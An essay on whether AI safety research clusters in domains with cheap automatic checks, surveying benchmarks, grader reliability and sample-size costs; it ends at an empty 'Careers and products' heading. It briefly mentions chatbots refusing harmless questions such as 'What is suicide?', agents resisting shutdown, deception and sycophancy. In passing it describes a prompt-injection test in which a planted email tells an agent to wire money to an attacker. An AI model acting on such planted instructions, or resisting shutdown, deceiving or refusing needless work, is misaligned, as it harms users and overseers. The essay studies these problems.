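# Why AI safety methods cluster in domains with cheap automatic checks

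## What is a cheap automatic check, and what would a streetlight effect be?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through error, misuse or goals their makers did not intend. Much of its practical work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers develop and test many of their methods on computer code, mathematics, and tasks where a model operates software tools under fixed rules. In these domains, a program can immediately check whether an output is right. Perhaps researchers work there because checking is easy, while the worst dangers lie elsewhere. This kind of bias is usually called the streetlight effect.

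### A bug fix and a reply

The drop-down date picker in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, used to crash when someone submitted an extremely large year. That bug is now one of 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test for AI models. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes how a grading service then applies the change to a frozen copy of the project and runs two sets of tests. The tests that failed on the broken code must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. The grading involves no person and gives the same result each time it is run.

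Now suppose we want to grade a chatbot's reply to someone who says they have lost their job and can't see the point of much any more. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), reports that most studies grade single replies to messages that researchers wrote, with human raters noting whether the reply shows empathy and gives a crisis line. Those features are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what we care about, which here is how the person fares over the following weeks. The review found no research that measures this by following young users over time. Giving a crisis line may also be a poor proxy, because in a qualitative study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one.

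Replies like this can still get an automatic score. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that automated evaluations rated a version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the company's desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This score measures how well replies fit a written guide, not what happened to any user.

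The two tasks allow different kinds of check. The Django tests are a mechanical verifier, which is a program that decides whether an output is correct without human or model judgement. An automated metric is a much broader category that covers any score computed without human involvement. It includes scores from a model judge, which is a language model or classifier that grades outputs or actions and can itself be wrong.

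### Five properties of a check

Five properties of a check matter for safety work: how much it costs per use, how quickly it returns a result, whether competent people or repeated runs agree on that result, how hard the check is to fool, and whether the result arrives before the output takes effect. A check is cheap if it costs little per use and returns results quickly, and automatic if it needs no person.

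The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: everyone agrees what a good solution is, verification takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank by how good they are. Wei wanted to explain which tasks AI learns easily in training, where a bad output usually leads only to a low score. Outside training, a bad output may do damage, so it matters a great deal whether the check comes first. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute gives the example of testing a drug. Giving it to a patient is the most direct test, but it can kill the patient before anyone learns that it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

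The table compares six common checks, two of which may be unfamiliar. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A tool-call rule checks an action before a model carries it out, and might block any bank transfer above a set sum.

| Check | Cost per use | Speed | Agreement about the verdict | Resistance to being fooled | Ready before the output takes effect? |
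|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Computing time | Seconds to minutes | Near total for a given set of tests | Moderate: wrong code can pass thin tests, right code can fail narrow ones | Yes, if someone has written the tests |
| Numeric answer matching | Almost nothing | Seconds at most | Total for one program; programs differ from each other | Seldom accepts a wrong answer, often rejects a right one | Only where someone already knows the answer |
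| Proof checkers | Computing time, plus the labour of formalising the problem | Usually seconds to minutes | Total, about the formal statement | Very high for the proof, lower for whether the statement captures the intended problem | Yes |
| Tool-call rules | Almost nothing | Milliseconds | Total on whether the rule applies; people may dispute the rule | High for the written condition, none for anything outside it | Yes |
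| Model judges | One or a few model calls | Seconds | Fair to good | Varies widely; some fall for trivial tricks | Usually |
| Expert panels | Hours of skilled labour | Days to weeks | Partial | Good against crude tricks, poor where experts share a mistake | Seldom |

Mechanical verifiers make more mistakes than their reputation suggests. The Django task is an example. Its hidden test requires the component to return exactly "0-0-0" for an impossible date, a detail the bug report never mentions. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that returning the submitted values also stops the crash but fails the test. They had two language models examine every task in SWE-bench Verified, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks for requiring unstated details like this. Tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of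 errors in automatic rewards, most of them about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a mechanical verifier supplies the reward. In one of those studies, an automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but still passed for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled.

Answer matchers fail mainly by being too strict. A matcher uses handwritten rules to compare a model's final answer with a stored one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that a matcher may reject "180 minutes" when the stored answer is "3 hours". Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured this by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Of four widely used matchers, the best accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the worst 53.8%, and two configurations of one software library disagreed on about half of the cases. One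 matcher also treated 10,001 as equal to 10,000 because it allowed a fixed percentage of error. The whole audit ran on ordinary processors with a limit of five seconds per item, so these checks take little compute. Each program is consistent with itself, but two programs may disagree about the same answer.

Proof checkers come closest to the ideal, but they certify only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and people can write the wrong statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and statements that nobody could prove.

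Model judges lean towards approval. Gupta and Joshi report that on a standard set of 500 competition problems, a model judge produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted), while a rule-based matcher produced none but rejected 10.4% of right answers. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. But a judge whose error rate is known can be very useful. Aggarwal and Hu in effect used a pair of model judges to find faults in a mechanical verifier. When they tested the pair on tasks whose status they already knew, it caught 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too demanding and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

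Experts are slow and expensive, and they miss things too. To build SWE-bench Verified, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in total. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of the 500 problems that were kept, choosing ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The rate for all 500 is lower because the sample was skewed towards suspicious cases, but three reviews per problem were plainly not enough to catch the flaws.

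### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How well a check can work depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do over what a research paper implies for practice. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down a rule for doing so.

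A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically mistaken. People tend to err in the same direction, so asking more of them does not cancel the errors. A likely example is judging whether the combined results of separate safety tests show that a model is safe. The tests share assumptions, so a reader who treats them as independent will be too confident. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research in a similar way, from "number-go-up" tasks through ordinary empirical science to conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about ordinary empirical science, because humanity has a decent record of evaluating it without a mechanical verifier.

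Tasks can be made easier to check. As Wei observes, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check. Jan Leike of Anthropic describes a more ambitious attempt in *Alignment is not solved*. One model plays an investigator and tries to lure the model under test into misbehaving, and a separate model grades the transcript. This produces a number for something as vague as good conduct. Leike calls the number very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. Converting a task in this way makes checking fast and inexpensive, but it does not by itself make experts agree with the verdict or make the judge harder to fool.

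### Contested harm and delayed harm

People often use "hard-to-measure harm" to mean both contested harm and delayed harm, which are different. A harm is contested when informed people disagree about whether the outcome is harmful, and delayed when it can't be seen until some time after the output is produced. If a flaw in a program lets a thief in a year from now, the harm is delayed, but nobody disputes that it is a harm. Some chatbots have refused even to answer the question "What is suicide?", a habit that researchers call exaggerated safety. The refusal is visible immediately, but people can still disagree about whether that much caution protects users or abandons them.

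Experts are less likely to agree on a verdict when the harm is contested. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in serious distress agreed 71–77% of the time. An automatic grader built on their ratings therefore has no single standard to match. It can reproduce the majority view or one clinician's view, but a high score gives no information about the cases where the clinicians disagreed.

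Delayed harm is hard to check for quickly, and so hard to catch before the output takes effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults were assigned to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants with the warm versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. A check based only on the first session would therefore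 have overrated the warm versions.

Studies that wait for the outcome can lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversation with invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) responded. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but such corrections rest on assumptions about the people who didn't reply. Developers understandably use simulations instead. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses on long conversations where a risk of suicide or self-harm emerges gradually. The tests simulated high-risk conversations and counted how often the model gave the intended reply, which provides evidence sooner by measuring a proxy instead of the outcome.

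### Where safety methods use checks

Self-correction is when a model revises its own output. It is intrinsic if the model gets no new information, and external if a tool, a person or another model gives it feedback, as when a coding model runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again.

A runtime guardrail checks a model's output or proposed action while the model is in use, and allows, blocks or changes it. Some guardrails use a model as the judge. A symbolic guardrail consists of program rules, like the tool-call rules in the table, and can guarantee that a stated condition holds.

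Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI work they could not judge well on their own. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Other proposals split a hard task into parts that a person can check.

### The drunkard's search

In research, the streetlight effect is a bias that comes from searching where observation is easy rather than where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a story in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a street lamp. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there, the man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013) traces the story to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and is looking for it in Copley Square. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the story to social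 science in 1964.

The joke is a little unfair to researchers. The drunk knows where he lost his keys, but nobody knows for certain which uses of AI are most dangerous. A safety method developed where results are easy to check automatically might also work where they are not. This is called transfer, the degree to which a method's benefit in one domain also appears in another. Noam Chomsky has told the same joke to describe ordinary science, which can only look where there is light.

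Saying that AI safety research has a streetlight effect involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The mildest is that the research is concentrated in checkable domains. Testing this requires taking a sample of safety papers, recording what each one tested its method on and what graded the result, and reporting the shares. Wei makes a related claim in the essay, that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have had agreed answers and fast, scalable, low-noise verification. But Wei gives no tally, and the claim is about AI benchmarks in general.

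Concentration of research in a few domains is a bias only if it exceeds what importance and tractability justify. Importance is how much harm a domain could produce, and tractability is how much progress a given effort would produce there. Geneticists spent decades on fruit flies because flies breed fast and many of the findings carried over to other animals. Code could play a similar role in AI safety. It is also a domain where an AI agent can do serious damage directly, so some of the concentration may reflect the danger. To show bias, a critic would have to compare research effort with estimated harm across domains, and find places where useful work was feasible but few people did it. Griffin's point about unsafe tests limits what counts as neglect, because some experiments, such as releasing a dangerous superintelligence to see what happens, should not be done.

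The most serious claim is that the concentration causes distortion, meaning that it leads people to false conclusions about safety. Supporting this claim requires evidence about what people inferred. Such evidence might show that a method that worked well on code failed on conversations with distressed users, and that a developer had relied on it there. A biased choice of domain need not cause distortion if researchers say openly that their results do not cover the domain they neglected. False conclusions can also come from a faulty check, even when the choice of domain is unbiased. By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after finding that its automatic tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

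## How concentrated is AI safety research in checkable domains?

Nearly all published AI safety work uses automatic scoring. In the largest count, 94% of safety papers at leading conferences did. The claim that this work is concentrated in checkable domains is more specific, because it covers only code, mathematics and rule-bound tool use. None of the surveys discussed below recorded which domain each safety method was tested in, so they can't show how much of the research falls in those domains. They counted related things, such as the type of evidence, the type of grader and the kinds of harm.

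### What safety papers use as evidence

The 94% figure comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a paper on the neglect of anti-Black racism in AI safety. It counts types of evidence because researchers have mostly documented racial harm by studying people and deployed systems. It covers the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It kept unclear cases as safety or ethics. A second model reread the 8,374 papers kept, removed those where safety or ethics was only a side note, and labelled the rest by topic, method and evidence. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

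| Method or type of evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of AI systems | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A paper can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Over six years, about 24 safety papers studied people, 17 drew on deployed systems and 9 audited a deployed system.

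To test the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family relabel samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep at the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to count. Most papers pass that second test, so two labellers would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the 85% corresponds to 0.46. One of the authors then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's label in 96 cases (73%). None of these tests covered the evidence labels, so the error rate behind the 94% is unknown.

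The 1% for human studies is probably too low because the labelling model read only titles and abstracts. If a team had people rate a few hundred outputs but mentioned only a benchmark score in the abstract, the model would miss the human ratings. Ethics papers have the same problem, so the gap between the two fields is more reliable than either column alone, although ethics researchers may have more reason to mention participants in an abstract.

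The 94% also can't be split into mechanical verifiers and other automatic scores. The labelling scheme separated model judges, human evaluation and formal proof, but the published comparison doesn't report their shares. An abstract may also say that a method halves the rate of harmful outputs without saying how those outputs were counted.

Which papers count as safety research also depends heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition centred on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader one that includes robustness, meaning how well a system handles unusual or hostile inputs. Of 1,882 papers in Roytburg and Miller's safety category, Silva and Oduro's screening classed only 27% as safety and put most of the others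 under reliability or general machine learning. A broader definition would probably not lower the share of automated metrics, though, because robustness papers typically report how often a model still gets the right answer on altered inputs.

It is hard to tell whether 94% is high because the only available comparison is with ethics papers, and it is an imperfect one. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, where benchmark scores are standard evidence, compared with 66% of the ethics papers. Silva and Oduro did not code the evidence in general machine learning papers, so 94% may be ordinary in that field. Subject matter also explains part of the gap. Safety researchers studying catastrophes that haven't happened have no victims to interview, while ethics researchers can interview people whom a hiring algorithm turned down.

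### Mechanical verifiers and model judges

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on building safety into a model before the final stage of training, lists the scorer for each of its 19 benchmarks. A model judge scored all ten benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests or wrongly refuses harmless ones. The judge even scored two sets of mathematics problems. Fixed rules scored only five benchmarks, all tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which measure whether the model is still capable rather than whether it is safe.

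That evidence comes from only one paper, but a wider review points the same way. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks. They report that the "truth" benchmark scores approximate is typically the verdict of an automated labeller or a model judge. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which look like mechanical test results regardless of how they were produced.

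Mechanical scoring is much more common for agents, models that act through software tools. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. By their count, 28 score with fixed rules, 7 use a model judge, 4 combine the two and 1 uses rubrics that people wrote for each task.

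One of the 28 is AgentDojo, which tests whether outsiders can hijack an agent. The agent handles tasks in a simulated office, bank or travel service, and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions, such as an email with an instruction to send money to the attacker. This attack is known as prompt injection. Afterwards, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money was sent, so nobody has to interpret what the agent wrote.

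Li and colleagues also describe model judges as the dominant scoring method, which contradicts their own tally. The tally is probably more reliable, since they coded every benchmark individually and released the codes. But no second person coded the benchmarks independently, and some cases were borderline.

Agent benchmarks are easier to score mechanically than chat benchmarks. Damage done by an agent often leaves a trace in the software, such as a missing file or an emptied account, while the harm done by a chatbot depends on what its words mean to someone. Mechanical scoring dominates in rule-bound tool use, which supports part of the concentration claim. But a good deal of safety research is on open conversation, where mechanical checks barely work and researchers have used model judges instead.

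Even for agents, the mechanical checks depend on an artificial setting. Li and colleagues classed 34 of the 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning the agent acts in an isolated environment built for the test, and only one used live systems. A program can recognise harm in a sandbox because the researchers decided in advance which events count as harmful.

### Automatic scores without stated rules

AgentHarm, another agent benchmark, includes a request to forge a passport. The agent should refuse, but its instructions don't include a rule that safety comes before obedience. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that this omission is typical. They searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026, found 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents, and looked for the requirements each one places on the agent.

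In one review of 80 benchmarks, 49 (61%) state no requirement at all. Another 19 (24%) give only broad goals with the key term left undefined, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". Seven (9%) state requirements that someone could verify from a record of the agent's actions. Under one of these, an airline agent can't help with a booking if any part of the flight has already been flown. The remaining five were unclear.

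In one survey, 70% of the benchmarks use rule-based scoring, while only 9% in the other state verifiable requirements. These figures are compatible because the surveys measured different things, in samples that overlap but are not the same. Designers can decide case by case which result passes, and a program can then apply that answer key instantly and consistently, even if nobody has written down what makes an action unsafe. For example, a refusal passes in the passport case, and the agent passes in the email case if no money moved.

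An answer key like this may not follow any coherent rule. CRMArenaPro tests agents that work with customer records. In one task, the agent must decline on privacy grounds to answer "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" (A lead is a potential customer.) Another task asks the same question but begins "After assessing recent discussions", and the agent is supposed to answer it. Hong and colleagues could not find a single requirement that fits both labels, although a program could still grade both tasks instantly.

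Automatic scoring is therefore much weaker than mechanical verification. A proof checker establishes that a proof is correct, while a program that compares an agent's action with a label establishes only that the two match. Whether the label is right depends on a judgement that outsiders often can't inspect. Coding benchmarks have this problem too, but unstated requirements affected about a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while agent-safety benchmarks usually state no requirement at all.

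Automatic scores can also hide disagreement about what counts as harmful. LPS-Bench treats an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user meant. Hong and colleagues disagree, because an agent that updates medical records may be safer if it does exactly what it is told. Readers could therefore disagree about whether a low score on this point shows a dangerous agent or a cautious one.

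It can be reasonable for a benchmark to state no rules, because developers who want to know whether a model has good sense can't give it the answers first, and real users rarely attach a safety policy to their requests. Hong and colleagues also have a position to defend, since they favour guardrails made of program rules, which need explicit requirements. They estimate that such guardrails could enforce 74% of the requirements they analysed in three benchmarks. They classified the requirements as vague or verifiable themselves, though they released their classifications for others to check.

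Their figures do show a marked concentration under the strictest standard. Only five of the 80 benchmarks give verifiable rules that apply across all of an agent's tasks. These five are all for agents built for a narrow job, four of them in customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules.

### Is the focus on code specific to safety?

Safety researchers might work on code because AI researchers in general do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared agent benchmarks with the US labour market in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks and had a language model match each sampled task to a government database of 1,016 occupations. In a manual check, annotators agreed with roughly nine in ten of the matches.

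The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, though these occupations account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, even though Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", especially the ease of verifying results, but they did not test this explanation.

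None of the 43 is a safety benchmark, so the study can't show directly whether safety research also focuses on programming. The catalogue by Li and colleagues suggests that agent-safety benchmarks cover a different mix of work. AgentDojo covers email, banking, travel and office tasks. AgentHarm has 11 categories of harm, including fraud and disinformation. SafePro draws its 275 tasks from 51 occupations, and MACHIAVELLI measures ethical behaviour in 134 text-based games. Judging by these examples, safety researchers have adopted agent research's sandboxes and simulated tools more than its focus on programming.

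Safety research also uses benchmarks that were not built to measure safety. Someone developing a way for models to correct their own mistakes needs tasks where mistakes are easy to identify, and may well borrow a coding or mathematics benchmark designed to measure ability. Li and colleagues excluded ability benchmarks such as SWE-bench, as well as papers that propose a defence without introducing a benchmark, so their count would not show any tilt towards code in this kind of work.

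### Which harms the benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they coded (81%) test only for risks that researchers had already defined, using triggers chosen beforehand. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar risk, and only seven go further. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. Yu and colleagues describe these counts as indicative trends because the coding was manual.

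About 68% of the benchmarks test a single exchange with a model, which makes delayed harm almost impossible to observe. For example, a user could slowly become dependent on a chatbot over several months without any single reply looking wrong.

However, researchers do test for contested harms. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 144 open safety datasets by Röttger and colleagues. Few of the datasets address emotional harm. The vast majority cover content that is dangerous, toxic, biased or invasive of privacy, which a grader can look for as soon as a model has produced the text. People often disagree about what counts as toxic or biased, but this has not stopped researchers from testing for them. Judging from these surveys, a delay before the harm appears looks like a bigger obstacle to testing than disagreement about what counts as harm, although none of them compared the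 type of harm with the type of grader.

Li and colleagues rated the coverage of agent benchmarks as high for tool misuse and privacy, but low for effects on the wider world, such as financial liability or physical injury. Only 6 of the 40 benchmarks test tendencies that come from the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown. Most of the others test how the agent responds to outside pressure from a malicious user, a planted instruction or other agents.

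*Measuring What Matters* (2025) sorts measures from the neighbouring field of AI ethics by the hazards and harms they can signal. It calls for evaluations that respond better to change over time and consider the whole system around a model. So researchers who don't call their work safety also have difficulty with delayed harm.

### Self-correction and guardrail papers

The concentration claim is mainly about methods, particularly self-correction and runtime guardrails, and the surveys provide little evidence on it. Silva and Oduro sorted their safety papers into 19 topics, but self-correction is not one of them. They found 124 papers (6% of the total) mainly about safeguards and 113 about scalable oversight. They did not record whether researchers tested these methods on code, mathematics, conversation or something else.

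They did record whether each abstract mentions harm that AI causes to people or social groups. General references to "harmful content" or catastrophe did not count. Only 8% of the safeguards papers and 5% of the scalable oversight papers mention such harm, compared with 22% of papers on attacking models to find weaknesses and 78% of ethics papers. The low figures for safeguards and scalable oversight suggest that researchers usually present these methods in terms of what the model does. This is consistent with testing the methods on code, but it doesn't prove that researchers test them that way.

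A direct count would be manageable. Someone could read the 124 safeguards papers and a sample of self-correction papers in full, and record the test domain, the grader and the harm each one addresses. Two people should classify the papers independently, because many papers use several benchmarks and the boundaries between domains are blurry. To learn whether safety research is unusually concentrated, they would also need to classify a sample of ordinary machine learning papers.

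### Earlier maps of the field

Earlier surveys, now mainly of historical interest, sorted safety research by topic. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) found eight groups of papers that cited one another heavily, with 15,197 papers in total. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. In a classic case, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after researchers made changes too small for people to see. A program can count such errors by comparing the classifier's answers with the known labels. Easy automatic scoring was therefore already common in safety research before chatbots arrived.

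*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives some evidence against concentration in checkable domains. Delaney and colleagues classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, with 31 papers (39%), was about improving human feedback, especially where people struggle to judge a model's output. So the companies published most on a problem that exists because easy, reliable checks are missing. But a paper on this problem may still test its solution on mathematics, where the researchers know the right answer, and this study did not record test domains either.

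All of these counts depend on what people publish. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which organises about 800 links, by its own description mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper on. Work with clear tasks and quick scores is easier to publish, so counting papers probably exaggerates how much of the field's effort goes there, though it is hard to guess by how much. Arb Research loosely estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting how models behave, largely in company teams, and Delaney and colleagues note that companies have commercial and security reasons to keep some safety research private.

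## Why do researchers choose tasks that a program can grade?

A program can grade thousands of outputs in an afternoon for a few dollars, which lets researchers detect improvements that a small expert study would miss. This is a good reason to choose gradable tasks if the results carry over to the cases that matter. Even if they don't, researchers have other incentives to choose these tasks, because existing benchmarks save work and a clear score helps them publish, win grants or improve products. Costs and sample sizes are easy to document, but the evidence about careers and money is mostly testimony.

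### The price of a label

*LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark about how AI papers build on earlier ones, estimates that paying people $10 an hour to label more than 100,000 papers would cost between $63,200 and $208,500. Labelling them automatically costs between $228 and $491.

Expert grading is expensive. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on the work of 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers, and had experts in each occupation compare the results. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages. The team, at OpenAI, considers expert grading better and recommends it, but also published an automated grader to reduce the cost. The automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

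Fast grading matters most when researchers try many ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each trial took about 30 minutes of training, followed by automatic scoring. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault, which would have been impractical if a panel of experts had to judge each trial. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. Agents like these probably give researchers more reason to choose tasks that a program can grade, because they reduce the cost of running experiments but not the cost of expert judgement.

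### How many labels does a test need?

Suppose a new self-correction method raises the share of acceptable answers from 50% to 55%. To detect this, researchers would grade one set of answers produced with the method and another produced without it. Statisticians call these two sets the arms of the experiment. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For pass/fail grades, the number of items needed in each arm is roughly:

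n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The values 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal curve, for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Here p is the pass rate and d is the difference to detect. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.05, each arm needs about 1,570 items.

If the grader gets 20% of the labels wrong at random, a true difference of 5 points between the arms shrinks to 3. The arm with a true pass rate of 50% still scores 50%, because the errors in each direction cancel out. The arm with a true pass rate of 55% scores 53%, because in every 100 answers the grader passes 44 of the 55 good ones (80%) and 9 of the 45 bad ones (20%).

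A grader's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. A formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) implies that the grader multiplies any true difference by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.6 here. Because the number of items needed depends on the square of the difference, it rises to about 4,360 per arm.

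The table shows the cost in both cases. The $86 comes from GDPval, and the other two prices are illustrative. They assume that an automatic check costs one cent, and that a clinician paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on a chatbot's reply, which costs $5.

| | All labels correct | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Items per arm | 1,570 | 4,360 |
| Labels for both arms | 3,140 | 8,720 |
| Cost at 1 cent per label | $31 | $87 |
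| Cost at $5 per label | $15,700 | $43,600 |
| Cost at $86 per label | $270,000 | $750,000 |

An error rate near 20% is realistic for experts. The GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time, as would two graders who each independently got about 18% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong. This estimate counts every disagreement as a mistake, which is unfair where experts simply value different things. For work of this sort, the fair comparison is therefore between $31 or $87 for a program and $750,000 for experts, whose reviews would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

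Researchers need fewer items if they test both versions on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for this paired design. If the two versions tend to succeed on the same items, with a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the required number to 785. But random label errors weaken the correlation. With 20% of labels wrong, it drops to 0.18, and pairing only reduces the requirement from 4,360 items to about 3,580. Accurate labels therefore reduce the required number of items by a larger factor when the design is paired.

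The median human evaluation covers only 100 items, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text. With 100 items in each arm, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The survey cites a suggestion that automatic metrics may be more reliable than human labels when there are too few labels. This is a serious argument for automatic grading, but only to the extent that the errors are random.

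Statistical power also justifies automatic grading better than it explains why researchers use it. If they chose automatic grading for its statistical power, they would presumably calculate that power. Yet *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found underpowered experiments throughout language-processing research, and Miller observed that published model evaluations mostly ignore the statistics of experiments. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software tool for such statistics, re-analysed one public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

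### Repeatable tests and ready-made benchmarks

Results graded by a program are easier to check, because anyone can rerun a test suite without having to reassemble a panel of nurses and lawyers. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits public benchmarks, shared code and reproducibility checklists with giving mainstream AI research a baseline of credibility. Repeatability is a sound reason to prefer mechanical grading, but safety researchers may not make much use of it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack test of its main claim. One person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

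Reusing a benchmark also saves the work of building one. The first reason Chen and colleagues give for studying their ten faults is that many already have public benchmarks. They contrast these faults with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight. They also argue that the work is comparatively safe to automate, because researchers can test a fix on an objective benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. That overstates the case, since language models grade some of their benchmarks.

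Researchers who reuse benchmarks inherit earlier researchers' choices. If a harm was skipped because it was hard to measure, later researchers have no benchmark for it and are likely to skip it too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is new or rare. But reusing benchmarks doesn't favour code in particular. The ten faults include social bias and privacy violations, and researchers can build a benchmark for a neglected area so that others can study it.

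### Careers and products

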